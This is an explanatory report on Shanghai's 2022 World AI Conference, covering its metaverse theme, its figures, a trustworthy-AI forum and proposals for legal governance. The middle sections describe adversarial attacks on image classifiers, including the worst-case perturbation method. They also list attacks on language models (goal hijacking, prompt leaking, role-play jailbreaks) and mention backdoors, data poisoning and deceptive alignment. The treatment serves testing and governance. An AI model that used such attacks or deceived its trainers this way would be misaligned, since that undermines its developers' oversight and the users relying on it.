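# The 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

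## How the 2022 conference was organised

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai with speeches, specialist forums, a trade exhibition and contests. Chinese central government ministries, national scientific bodies and the city government have hosted it since 2018. The fifth edition ran from 1 to 3 September 2022, three months after Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown ended and three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main theme was the metaverse, shared virtual spaces that link to physical places or activities and that people often enter through headsets or phones. The programme also included forums on trustworthy AI, law, ethics and social governance. On 22 September the city's legislature adopted a regulation to promote the AI industry.

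### The series and its hosts

The hosts in 2022 included the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Shanghai government, as Xinmin Evening News (2022), a Shanghai newspaper, reported from the city's press conference on 26 August. The Chinese Academy of Engineering was another co-host, and nearly 30 of its members attended the opening and the forums, according to the academy's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022). The officials who spoke for the organising committee came from the city's industry department. They included the department's director, Wu Jincheng, who reviewed the previous year's event at a planning meeting in February, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022).

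City officials treat the event largely as a tool of industrial policy. An opening-day editorial in Wenhui Daily (2022), another city newspaper, said that Shanghai used the conference to gather expertise, recruit skilled people and build industry. The editorial linked the conference to the arrival of several research bodies, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. China Daily's *5th WAIC to spotlight metaverse* (2022) described WAIC first as a showcase for applications, then as an accelerator for industry and last as a governance forum.

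The first edition took place in 2018. The organisers held the 2020 edition mostly online because of the pandemic, with livestreamed sessions and a 3D virtual exhibition. Governance became more prominent later. In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance to the conference and to its English name, and the meeting issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a statement of general positions on safety, ethics, data, employment and international cooperation. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping then gave the keynote address at the opening to officials and business leaders from more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

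The trade fair grew over the same years. In 2022, about 200 exhibitors filled 15,000 square metres. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Guide to WAIC 2024* (2024) reported more than 500 companies and 52,000 square metres. The city's visitors' page for the 2026 edition, *Participate and Explore* (2026), reported more than 1,100 companies.

### After the lockdown

Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, was locked down for 65 days. The authorities lifted most of the lockdown on 1 June 2022, but at least 650,000 residents still could not leave their homes, as the BBC reported in *Shanghai lockdown* (2022). Everyone else needed a green health code on a smartphone to enter most places, and a negative Covid test from the previous 72 hours to ride public transport or enter banks or malls.

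At the February meeting, the organisers scheduled the conference for 7 to 9 July. By 2 August they had moved the start to 1 September, as the commission announced in *The 30-day Countdown Press Conference of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2022* (2022). The August notice gives no reason for the change, but the lockdown, which fell between the two announcements, probably explains it.

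WAIC was among the first exhibitions and conferences to restart in Shanghai. In-person visitors, speakers and exhibitors had to show a negative COVID-19 test from the previous 24 hours, and indoor meetings required N95 masks. The organisers moved many events online because of these controls, according to SHINE's *Top AI event set to open with tech innovations, metaverse experience* (2022). Sixth Tone's *Robots, Cameras, and More* (2022) described one exhibit, a COVID-19 testing robot arm from the Shanghai company Flexiv, which took a throat swab in about 28 seconds and, by the company's count, could test 240 people in two hours.

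### Why the metaverse

The English theme was "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse". The Chinese slogan refers more clearly to the metaverse, because its second half begins with *yuan*, the first character of the Chinese word for it.

The word "metaverse" comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, in which people meet in a three-dimensional virtual world. Shanghai Daily (2022) defined the metaverse as a network of such worlds "focused on social connection", but its examples from the conference had little to do with social connection. They included an unstaffed shop that recognised its customers, a system that predicted the course and market effects of a sugar shipment from Brazil, and a steelworks whose engineer controlled the furnace through a digital twin (a virtual copy of the plant that follows the real one). Li (2022), in *Where the metaverse and virtual avatars come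 to life*, conceded that the term was still "somewhat vague" to many people.

On 8 July Wu Jincheng presented the city's metaverse action plan, one of three plans for new industries that the city hoped would speed its economic recovery. The other two covered low-carbon industry and smart devices. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2022) lists the metaverse targets: an industry worth 350 billion yuan by 2025, ten internationally competitive companies, a hundred specialised ones, and more than fifty demonstration projects. The city planned a 10-billion-yuan fund to support them and promised to guard against financial speculation. Xuhui, a district that hosted part of the conference, later introduced its own support policies.

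The official who introduced the metaverse plan in July also represented the conference publicly in August, and his department was involved in both. The theme seems to have been chosen more to launch a local industrial policy than to reflect what AI researchers were working on. China Daily came close to saying so when it wrote that the city would use WAIC to demonstrate its capabilities in the field.

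Speakers at the forums were enthusiastic about the metaverse but had some doubts. Xinmin Evening News asked in *大热元宇宙如何“以虚向实”？* (2022) how the metaverse might serve the real economy. Xing Jie, who edited a white paper on the metaverse in Chinese cities, compared the moment to 1994, which Xing considered the first year of the internet. The white paper ranked Shanghai and Beijing highest, but the largest component of its ranking, at 30 per cent, was the number and rank of the policies a city had issued, so a city could move up by issuing more of them. Shangguan Yun, who heads a digital-collectibles company, said that a single digital human or virtual scene cost from hundreds of thousands to several million yuan to make, and that nobody could yet store or transmit touch signals. The newspaper cited a forecast that the metaverse was still five to ten years from practical use.

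### What the speakers said at the opening

Jin Zhuanglong, the industry minister, spoke by video. *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Wang, 2022) reports that he described Shanghai as the centre of China's innovative AI development and put the country's core AI industry at more than 400 billion yuan and 3,000 companies. He said the ministry would "coordinate development and safety" while working to integrate AI with the real economy. That phrase is the only reference to safety in Wang's account of the speech.

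Mayor Gong Zheng said that Shanghai's larger AI companies, those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, had a combined output of more than 300 billion yuan in 2021. The city also had about a third of the country's specialised AI talent. The mayor's figure and the minister's almost certainly measure different things, because otherwise Shanghai would account for roughly three-quarters of the national industry. The minister's "core" industry is probably a narrower category than the full output of every company the city classes as an AI company. Wenhui Daily gave a different figure for Shanghai's larger companies in its editorial that morning, 350 billion yuan.

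The company heads talked mostly about business. Ken Hu of Huawei called for a national network to connect computing centres and urged companies and universities to share the cost of developing large models instead of duplicating the work. Robin Li of the search company Baidu said Baidu already made some of its videos with generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) at a tenth of the cost of human work. Cristiano Amon of the American chip company Qualcomm addressed the theme more directly and predicted that the metaverse would push AI processing out of data centres and closer to users. TechNode's *Exploring WAIC 2022* (2022) reported all three speeches.

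On the eve of the conference, the United States told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling certain high-end chips to China. Qu and Cao (2022) noted in *China's biggest AI forum kicks off in Shanghai* that China's foreign ministry criticised the ban as "technology hegemonism" on the same day the conference gave Nvidia one of its five top awards, for a 3D simulation platform. They also called the list of speakers "relatively low key" compared with those of earlier years.

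### In the halls and online

The main venue was the Shanghai World Expo Center, with further sites at Zhangjiang in Pudong and on the West Bund in Xuhui. At the exhibition, TechNode's staff typed "Godzilla in the Moonlight" into Yige, Baidu's image generator, which produced seven pictures in different styles in two minutes. They also saw the BR100, an AI processor from the Shanghai company Biren, whose representative presented it as a rival to Nvidia's forthcoming H100. Biren had not said when mass production would begin. The exhibits also included driverless port trucks and augmented-reality glasses for factory technicians. About 30 per cent of the exhibitors were at WAIC for the first time.

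In *[In Photos] World AI Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2022), Ren reported that Hu spoke in person, while Amon and John Riccitiello, head of the American software company Unity, appeared online. A virtual host named Shen Xiaoya performed on stage. The organisers also arranged five parallel venues outside mainland China, in North America, Europe, Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong. The press coverage suggests that the event had a solid local presence, while foreign participants mostly took part remotely.

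The Shanghai design company Fengyuzhu built a virtual venue, "WAIC Meta Planet", for people who stayed at home. It modelled the venue on two conference buildings, one at Zhangjiang and one at Lingang on the city's edge. Visitors chose their avatar's skin colour, hair and glasses, then explored halls, watched sessions and looked at products. They could also collect two official digital souvenirs. Xinmin Evening News presented this as the conference's first appearance in the metaverse, but had earlier described it as an upgrade of the "cloud" venue, exhibition and platform of previous years. The earlier description seems more accurate, since the conference had already held a virtual exhibition in 2020.

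### The closing figures

Xinmin Evening News (2022) published the totals on 4 September without naming a source. They appear to come from the organisers, because the report repeats the event's promotional language and some of the numbers match those given at the press conference a week earlier.

The figures announced before the conference and those in the closing report match most closely for guests. On 26 August the city said that more than 500 leading guests had confirmed, including four winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, one Nobel laureate, one Fields medallist, over 80 members of national academies and over 20 university heads. The closing report has the same numbers, plus one winner of the Marr Prize for computer vision. Everyone may have come, but it is at least as likely that the organisers reused the list of confirmations. In either case, the total does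 not separate guests who attended in person from those who joined online.

The count of 121 events covers the whole programme, from the opening ceremony to small forums, and does not measure attendance.

By 2 p.m. on the last day, the virtual venue had received 370,000 visits. Total online viewing had reached 638 million, across more than 700 broadcasters and streaming outlets and some 2,000 other online channels. Both figures are in *renci*, a Chinese unit that counts occasions rather than individuals, so a person who opened three streams would normally count three times. The newspaper did not say how long somebody had to watch to count as a viewer. The commission had reported 383 million online viewers for 2021, but much of the increase could come from a wider spread of channels rather than a larger audience. In 2022, views outnumbered visits to the virtual venue by about 1,700 to one,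 which suggests that most of the online audience watched ordinary video rather than using the metaverse. The commission also reported 140,000 on-site participants for 2021, but the closing report for 2022 gives no equivalent figure.

Companies signed 25 projects, eight on stage and 17 in the virtual venue, with a planned investment of nearly 15 billion yuan. The equivalent a year earlier was 26 projects and more than 10 billion yuan. These figures are commitments made at a ceremony, so they do not show how much the companies later spent or whether they would have invested in Shanghai without the conference.

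Official totals for the first four editions differ widely. Wu Jincheng told reporters in August that past conferences had produced more than 200 projects worth over 60 billion yuan, as Jin (2022) reported in *Shanghai Is Emerging as New AI Tech Hub, Official Says*. A week later, Wang reported 155 projects worth 110.7 billion yuan, citing another news site that attributed the figures to the organiser. Neither report explains how its figures were calculated.

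### The four parts of the programme

The organisers sorted the forums into four areas: technology, industrial applications, law and ethics, and "ecosystem building", which in practice meant business networks. Within these they listed more than 30 specialist subjects, including generative AI, brain-computer interfaces and trustworthy AI, the conference's label for AI that is meant to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Xinmin Evening News did not break down the 121 events by area, so the totals do not show what share went to law and ethics.

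Besides the forums, the organisers held an exhibition, contests, demonstrations and a jobs fair where some 600 companies advertised more than 10,000 posts. At the closing ceremony, the organisers began raising a one-billion-yuan fund for the city's new industries and announced a ten-billion-yuan credit scheme.

At the conference, "governance" meant both rules for AI and the use of AI to run a city. For the second purpose, Yangpu District launched a centre for AI and social governance on 2 September with local universities and the technology company Alibaba. Shanghai Daily reported that the centre would develop AI for use in neighbourhoods and districts until 2026 and was to offer a model for other Chinese cities by 2035.

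## The trustworthy AI forum and its testing tools

The main forum on trustworthy AI took place on 1 September at an art museum on the West Bund. The hosts were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. They had already published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) together, which was China's first high-profile white paper on the subject, according to MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021).

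### The forum of 1 September

More than 20 experts, officials and company representatives took part in the forum. Shang Yuying, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, said that data privacy, algorithmic bias and security risks had attracted attention worldwide. Wei Ran, CAICT's chief engineer, announced an evaluation scheme for trustworthy AI. Tao Dacheng, the director of JD Explore Academy, and CAICT officials opened a joint laboratory between the academy and CAICT's East China branch. The hosts also released an industry report that surveyed trends, mapped the companies and institutes in the field, and made recommendations. The most detailed account of the forum is *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, by OPPO Amber Lab, the security laboratory of a phone maker that supported the event. It circulates in a version that another website condensed.

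Wei's scheme covers product capability, maturity of application and risk control. OPPO Amber Lab does not give pass marks or a list of products. For scale, a Chinese industry alliance's first evaluations of commercial AI systems, published in 2020, covered 16 systems from 11 companies. CAICT later described those results as an important reference for buyers, but did not report how many systems had failed.

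The laboratory and the report both tied CAICT closely to companies that sell AI. Those ties probably help the institute design realistic tests, since the companies have the models and the engineers. They also give buyers reason to ask how independent the institute's evaluations are.

### What CAICT meant by trustworthy AI

Five months before the forum, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) defined trustworthy AI as a method for putting governance requirements into practice in industry. The definition covers how a company manages, develops and operates a system, as well as the finished product. Nobody can test a whole method at once, but testers can check the properties that CAICT lists: security, stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Other lists are longer, such as the one in *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), which includes generalisation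 (whether a model works on data unlike its training data) and reproducibility.

Stability is the easiest of these to measure. CAICT describes attackers putting a pattern on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it as a speed limit sign, or wearing printed glasses that cause errors in face recognition. A tester can stage such attacks and count the errors. CAICT also mentions "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and "backdoors", which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

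CAICT considered work on explainability to be at an early stage. Researchers could visualise what happens inside a model, trace a prediction to particular training examples or input features, or build a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single decision. Testers still need a way to judge whether the explanations these methods produce are right.

To make AI systems fairer, CAICT recommended using more varied datasets, checking their quality regularly and building a numerical measure of fair decisions into algorithms. A tester might compare how often a face-matching system wrongly rejects men and women. The choice of measure matters because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

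Privacy protection depended mainly on "privacy computing", a group of techniques that let several parties use data together without showing it to one another. These techniques are used to build a system. Testing the finished model still requires attacking it to see whether it leaks information about the people in its training data.

CAICT also warned that the properties can conflict, so work on one may damage another. A single trustworthiness score would hide these conflicts. CAICT called for research on the whole system, including the operating system, software libraries and hardware.

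### How an adversarial test works

An adversarial test makes small deliberate changes to an input to see whether a model's answer becomes wrong. For an image classifier, it usually has four steps:

1. The tester collects images with known correct labels and records how many the model classifies correctly.
2. The tester sets a limit on how far each image may change, usually low enough that a person would hardly notice.
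3. For each correctly classified image, the tester searches within that limit for a change that makes the answer wrong.
4. The tester counts the images that the model still classifies correctly.

In the third step the tester is looking for the worst-case change, which researchers usually write as:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε**

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change made to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on that change. On the common scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 lets the tester make each pixel at most 8 steps lighter or darker.

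The search method depends on what the tester can see. In a "white-box" attack, the tester has the model's internal parameters and can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. The tester changes every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. In a "black-box" attack, the tester sees only the model's answers, so tries many variations. A "transfer" attack uses changes developed on a different model.

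Tiny changes to many pixels can change a model's answer because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An image scores 1.5. If the tester moves every pixel by 0.02, or 2 per cent of the scale, in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, and the answer changes.

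In a hypothetical test on 1,000 photographs of road signs, the model classifies 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. The attack finds a harmful change for 380 of those 950, leaving 570 correct answers and an accuracy under attack of 57 per cent. A second tester searches for longer and finds harmful changes for 620 of the 950, so accuracy under attack falls to 33 per cent, although the model and the limit are the same.

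A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack may have missed one, so the true worst-case accuracy in the example is 33 per cent or lower. If a vendor reports a high score without describing the attack, readers cannot tell whether the model is strong or the test was weak.

Even a thorough search covers only the kind of change the tester chose. A limit on pixel values leaves out fog, an unusual camera angle or a large sticker. The tester also cannot tell from the score whether the training data contained a backdoor, whether errors fall more heavily on one group, or whether anybody should use the system for its intended purpose.

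### Ant Group's testing platform

At the forum, Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, launched an AI security testing platform with Tsinghua University and CAICT. AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference* calls it "AntJian" and says developers could test the robustness of their models for free. Robustness here means roughly what CAICT calls stability.

In its press release, Ant Group promised a complete service, from adversarial tests to defences and repairs, that would find a model's weaknesses with a single click. The company also said its software made the computation dozens of times faster, but did not say faster than what. Speed matters in this kind of test because a faster search can try more changes in the same time, but the release contains no test results. Help Net Security's *Ant Group supports industrial collaborations in the digital economy*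 repeats most of the announcement nearly word for word, so it adds no independent evidence.

The platform's first version offered only robustness evaluation, although the launch had described a broader tool. Ant Group said other functions would follow. The first version therefore covered stability and some of security from CAICT's list, but not fairness, privacy or explainability.

CAICT's role in the platform is unclear. Ant Group named it as a partner in the launch, but a case study in *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on trustworthy large models by SenseTime and CAICT, credited only Ant Group and Tsinghua with developing the platform. CAICT may have endorsed the platform without building it.

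Ant Group and Tsinghua released version 2.0 at the next conference, on 7 July 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn Chinese companies into large language models. These models need a different kind of test because a request for advice has many acceptable answers and many harmful ones, while a road sign has one correct label. Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0”* (2023) reported that the new version used one generative model to test another. It produced large numbers of leading prompts, imitated criminals' methods and wrote a report on the weaknesses it found. Li Junkui, an Ant Group executive, compared it to a security hacker who never sleeps.

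SenseTime and CAICT describe the attacks that testers were using on large models by then. In "goal hijacking", a prompt makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choosing. "Prompt leaking" extracts the developer's hidden instructions, and a "jailbreak" uses role play or an invented scenario to get past the model's filters. Testers also add spelling mistakes, synonyms or irrelevant text to prompts and check whether the answers stay consistent.

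Version 2.0 sorted risks into data security, content security and ethics, and divided these into more than 200 labels. Ant Group based the labels on Chinese law, academic research and the needs of companies. Huanqiu's examples of the labels include personal privacy, crime and bias, as well as ideology. A good score would therefore partly reflect whether a model follows China's content rules, which a foreign developer might not count as safety.

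The new version could also detect AI-generated text and images, and it rated explanations on seven dimensions, including completeness, accuracy and stability. According to the 2023 case study, however, the explanation tool worked only on images and tables, so it did not cover the text of the language models that had led to the new version. Neither Huanqiu nor the case study reports how many models the platform had tested or how often it missed a known weakness.

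### SenseTime's white paper

SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, also presented testing as the next stage of AI governance. It released *AI Governance for Balanced Development* (2022) at the conference. In its press release, SenseTime (2022) said governance had moved from principles to policies and then to technical verification.

The white paper has three principles. "Human-centred" means the company should respect human rights and cultural differences, protect personal information and apply technology without bias. "Controllable technology" means people develop AI, control it and bear responsibility for its effects. "Sustainable development" covers society, the economy, culture and the environment. Xu Li, the chief executive, argued that AI should be governed as it develops, because regulating it too early may hold it back and regulating it too late may lead to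 disaster.

SenseTime set up an ethics committee in January 2020, with four members from inside the company and two from outside. Reviewers sort products into five grades:

- **E0:** products without AI functions.
- **E1:** products with no obvious effect on safety, individual rights, fair markets, public security or the environment.
- **E2:** products with an indirect or potentially important effect on them.
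- **E3:** products that bear on them directly.
- **E4:** products that break the law or the company's principles, which SenseTime prohibits.

SenseTime says it reviews every AI product when the project starts, before release and during operation. The company can reject a proposal, stop development or withdraw a product. It also tests models with white-box, black-box, transfer and physical attacks, and with backdoors. Engineers use repair tools on models that fail, and a separate filter screens incoming data for adversarial inputs.

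The evidence for all this is thin. SenseTime lists certificates for information security and privacy management, which cover the company's procedures, not the effects of a particular product. It also cites favourable mentions by the Chinese edition of Harvard Business Review and by the industry alliance. It gives no test scores and does not say how many products the reviewers rejected or changed. The only product it discusses at length is a robot that plays Chinese chess with children, in a passage that reads much like an advertisement. A face-recognition system for a city's police would have been a harder and more useful example.

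The US government had accused SenseTime of involvement in that kind of use. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted the company's access to American technology over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In December 2021 the Treasury Department barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, saying it had developed face-recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded, said they reflected a misunderstanding of the company, and described itself as caught in geopolitical tensions. Both measures were administrative decisions, not court findings.

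SenseTime mentions neither Xinjiang nor the sanctions in the white paper. If applied as written, its principles would seem to prohibit software that singles out an ethnic group for surveillance. But the company itself decides whether a product belongs in E3, which it may sell, or E4, which it may not. A record of past decisions would let outsiders judge how it makes that choice. Robustness tests cannot settle which category a product belongs in, because a system that still recognises people who try to disguise themselves would score better and also be more useful for surveillance.

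### Risks discussed in 2022 and 2024

Reports of the 2022 conference mostly mention risks from systems already in use. Shang's list of privacy, bias and security is typical. At a summit on 3 September, experts discussed data security and privacy computing in finance, healthcare and cross-border data services, according to AntTech's *Trusted Privacy Computing Summit at the 2022 World AI Conference*. Xinmin (2022) also covered fraud with doctored identity papers, invoices and contracts, and described a tool from the Shanghai company INTSIG that marks the altered parts of an image on a heat map.

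None of these accounts mentions a talk on loss of human control, the risk that people may become unable to direct or stop an advanced AI system. Somebody may well have raised the subject in a session that went unreported, since newspapers covered only a few of the 121 events and companies wrote mainly about their own products.

The trustworthy AI forum's hosts knew of related concerns. Their 2021 white paper recommended caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks), according to a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. SenseTime's white paper also covers human control, but as a requirement for individual products, which should stop and let a person take over if they break down. By December 2023, SenseTime and CAICT were warning of a problem closer to loss of control: "deceptive" alignment,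 in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without taking on the values its developers intended.

At the 2024 conference, speakers discussed the risk openly. Wenhui Daily reported that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who had served on the editorial board of SenseTime's 2022 white paper, listed loss of control as one of the technical challenges of frontier AI. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a co-author of the 2021 review by Li and colleagues, recalled a statement by hundreds of scientists calling AI risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newspaper counted at least ten high-level sessions on safety and governance.

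ChatGPT and its successors probably account for much of the change, but the two years are hard to compare. Governance was the official theme in 2024, so reporters were looking for such remarks, whereas in 2022 they were writing about the metaverse. Speakers in 2024 also spent much of their time on subjects other than loss of control, including data protection, false or biased output, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Xue himself warned against regulation that ran too far ahead of the industry.

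Gary Marcus, an American critic of the large AI companies, proposed that independent specialists test and audit AI systems before large-scale release, as happens in commercial aviation.

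## Proposals for governing the metaverse and AI-generated content

Most of the reported speakers at the conference's sessions on law, ethics and society came from Shanghai universities. The universities' accounts often give a speaker's title and conclusion but omit the argument. A few proposals, though, are specific enough to compare with what Chinese regulators did later.

### The law, ethics and society forums

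The most specific proposal at the Rule of Law Forum was to add an article on "commercial data" to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. It came from Kong Xiangjun, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to *SJTU Scholars Delivered Keynote Speeches at the 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022), by the university's KoGuan School of Law. Liu Wei, a colleague, attended in Kong's place because of epidemic controls.

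A company often has no copyright in a large dataset it compiles, and it cannot claim the data as a trade secret if they are on a public website. A competition rule would let the company object to how a rival took the data without first proving ownership. In November 2022, China's market regulator included an article on commercial data in a draft amendment to the competition law. Since October 2025, the law has barred companies from taking a competitor's lawfully held data by fraud, coercion or breaking technical protections. Kong presented the rule as a way to carry out an existing central policy on data property, so the amendment is not evidence that the forum had any influence.

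The Shanghai Law Society probably organised the forum. Its president, Cui, edits the yearbook *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)*, which includes a digest of the 2021 forum and a special report on the legal governance of the metaverse.

The theme of the Rule of Law Youth Forum, held on the afternoon of 2 September, translates as "The metaverse: a digital world where human rules apply". The organisers invited 13 young scholars from China and abroad to define the metaverse and propose rules for it, according to an announcement on the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, *重磅阵容丨2022世界人工智能大会法治青年论坛演讲嘉宾*. At least one of the scholars, Yan Yichao, worked on computer vision, not law.

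Speakers elsewhere at the conference disagreed about who should enforce such rules. Wu Ming, chief technology officer of the blockchain company Conflux, expected the metaverse to be too open for users to rely on trusted companies as they mostly do on the internet. Wu preferred smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Zhou Hanmin, a vice-chair of Shanghai's political advisory body, wanted legislators to act early and to study which law applies when a dispute crosses borders or platforms. Xinmin Evening News reported both views.

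Peng Chengxin, the dean of Jiao Tong's law school, also spoke at the Asian Science and Technology Forum on Ethical Governance and Sustainable Development, where he discussed the role of law in digital ethics. Li Yang, a professor at the school, proposed a research project to create an international index for assessing internet courts, which in China are specialist courts for online disputes. Li also hoped to spread China's experience of building such courts. Pursuing both aims would make it harder to convince other countries that the index was neutral. The law school does not name the forum's host.

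Tongji University and the government of Yangpu District hosted the Intelligent Society Forum on 2 September, on the theme "Intelligent Society and Collaborative Governance". Tongji Law School's *The Intelligent Society Forum of 2022 WAIC is Successfully Held* (2022) lists Lu Shanghong from the national internet regulator and Mao Lijuan from the city's education commission among the speakers. Shi Qian, a deputy dean of Tongji's School of Economics and Management, presented an "Experimental Plan" to make Yangpu a national sample of social governance with AI, according to the school's *2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference · Intelligent Society Forum Successfully Held* (2022). Neither school explains what the experiments would test or how anyone would judge the results.

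One expert at the Tongji forum asked whether a self-driving car about to hit a pedestrian should protect its passengers or swerve into a barrier or another vehicle. Xinmin reported this dilemma alongside American crash figures, which it appears to have misread. The newspaper attributed 392 crashes to a single brand and linked 273 of them to automated driving. In the American regulator's data, 392 was the total for all manufacturers' driver-assistance systems, and Tesla accounted for 273. The newspaper also described drivers who drank or slept while the software drove, a more ordinary danger than the expert's dilemma.

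### Harassment of an avatar

In its account of the metaverse forums, Xinmin Evening News mentioned sexual harassment, currency speculation and leaks of personal data. Xie Fei, president of the games company Century Huatong, called for more government supervision but doubted that law alone could solve such problems soon. Xie hoped that teaching people sound values might reduce the risk.

Xinmin Weekly described two cases of harassment in virtual reality. The first happened in VRChat, a social game in which a headset transfers a player's movements to an avatar. A woman was asleep with her headset on when an acquaintance entered her virtual room and simulated sex on top of her avatar. She said she was not physically hurt but felt distressed. In the second case, three or four male players harassed a 21-year-old woman about a minute after she entered Meta's Horizon Venues. Honi Soit, an Australian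 student newspaper, reported that two users similarly harassed a 21-year-old researcher in Horizon Worlds, a different Meta product, so Xinmin Weekly may have merged two incidents.

Meta added a "personal boundary" in February 2022, an invisible barrier that keeps other avatars at a distance. It can prevent simulated touching, but not remarks or gestures from further away.

The magazine considered it difficult to class such acts as rape or indecency. Rape does not fit because Chinese criminal law requires sexual intercourse, but forcible indecency comes closer. In 2018 China's top prosecutors published a model case in which a man was convicted of molesting a child he had never touched, after he forced her to send him a nude photograph. But that man made the girl expose her own body, while the VRChat player acted only on an image. Coercion is also harder to show when a user is awake and can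 take off the headset.

China's Civil Code fits better because its article on sexual harassment covers unwelcome conduct through words, text, images or physical behaviour, and does not require touching. The victim can sue, but she must first find out who controlled the other avatar, and that person may live abroad. Compensation for mental distress generally requires serious harm. The public-order rules of 2022 also punished people who repeatedly sent obscene or insulting messages, but they might not cover a single incident.

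Common-law countries have a similar problem. Battery requires contact with a person's body or something closely connected to it. In 1967 the Texas Supreme Court upheld a man's battery claim after a hotel employee snatched a plate from his hand. A lawyer could argue that an avatar that copies its user's movements is at least as close to that person as a plate. The defense could reply that the employee touched a physical object the man was holding, while nobody touched anything the VRChat user was holding or wearing. She could instead sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but would have to prove extreme conduct and severe distress.

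Legal scholars McGlynn and Rigotti (2025) argue in *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* that current laws deal inadequately with virtual sexual abuse and that people often trivialise it. They propose a new category, "meta-rape", to convey how intense and bodily the abuse can feel, especially with haptic devices, which reproduce touch. Their earlier summary, *Meta-Rape* (2024), defines the term broadly enough to include sexual harassment in the metaverse. That breadth may help researchers describe a pattern of abuse, but a criminal court would still have to distinguish a crude remark from a simulated rape.

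Zheng Ge, another Jiao Tong law professor, told the youth forum that the answers to the metaverse's key problems depend mainly on present policy and legal choices. The law school's account does not give Zheng's reasons, but the VRChat case shows why the conclusion is plausible, since it raises questions that better headsets will not settle. People can agree on what one avatar did to another and still disagree about the law, because legislators have not decided whether sexual offences should protect only the body or also a person's dignity in a virtual one. Legislators could also require platforms to turn on protective barriers by default, or to keep records that would identify an attacker.

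Other Chinese scholars worked on more general schemes. *Theoretical Construction of Metaverse Regulation and Chinese Solution* (2022) argues that existing internet law can extend to the metaverse but will leave gaps if separate virtual worlds with their own internal rules connect to one another. *Application Dilemmas and Legal Regulation of the Metaverse* proposes matching rules to risk, ranging from prohibition in principle, through continuous supervision, to industry self-regulation.

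On 28 September, after the conference, Tongji's law school and Yangpu's prosecutors held a seminar on "Legal Risks and Countermeasures in the Development of the Metauniverse" (2022), where criminal lawyers mainly discussed data. Yu Gaizhi of Jiao Tong argued that criminal law focused too much on stopping people from acquiring data and should instead punish its misuse, with new offences for abusing algorithms and illegally providing algorithm services. The published summary does not mention harassment.

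### The white paper on AI-generated content

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and JD Explore Academy, which hosted the trustworthy AI forum, released a white paper on AI-generated content at the conference's industrial metaverse forum. CAICT also began organising a metaverse industry alliance there, which attracted nearly 200 organisations, according to ChainCatcher's *Nearly 200 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu, and Qualcomm, have joined*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, later published a partial translation, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, which covers only the chapters on uses and problems. The definition of AI-generated content, the account of the technology and the recommendations are in the Chinese original, *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022).

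Generative AI learns patterns from existing material and uses them to produce new examples. A classifier, by contrast, only assigns labels to what it receives. CAICT and JD found no agreed definition of AI-generated content. They described it as a category of content, a way of producing content and a set of techniques, and wrote mainly about the techniques. They divided these into three groups:

- **Digital twinning** converts real things into digital form, and includes repairing damaged images and turning speech into text.
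- **Editing** changes selected features, such as the age of a face or the weather in a driving simulation.
- **Creation** produces new content, either by imitating a body of work or by combining concepts.

This is wider than what most people now mean by generative AI, since it takes in transcription and film restoration.

The technical chapter explains how image generation improved. A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct its training images, then samples from the patterns it has learned to make new ones. A generative adversarial network trains one model to make images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and uses the second model's output to improve the first. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step. CAICT and JD mentioned them only in a list of other methods, although OpenAI's DALL-E 2 already used one.

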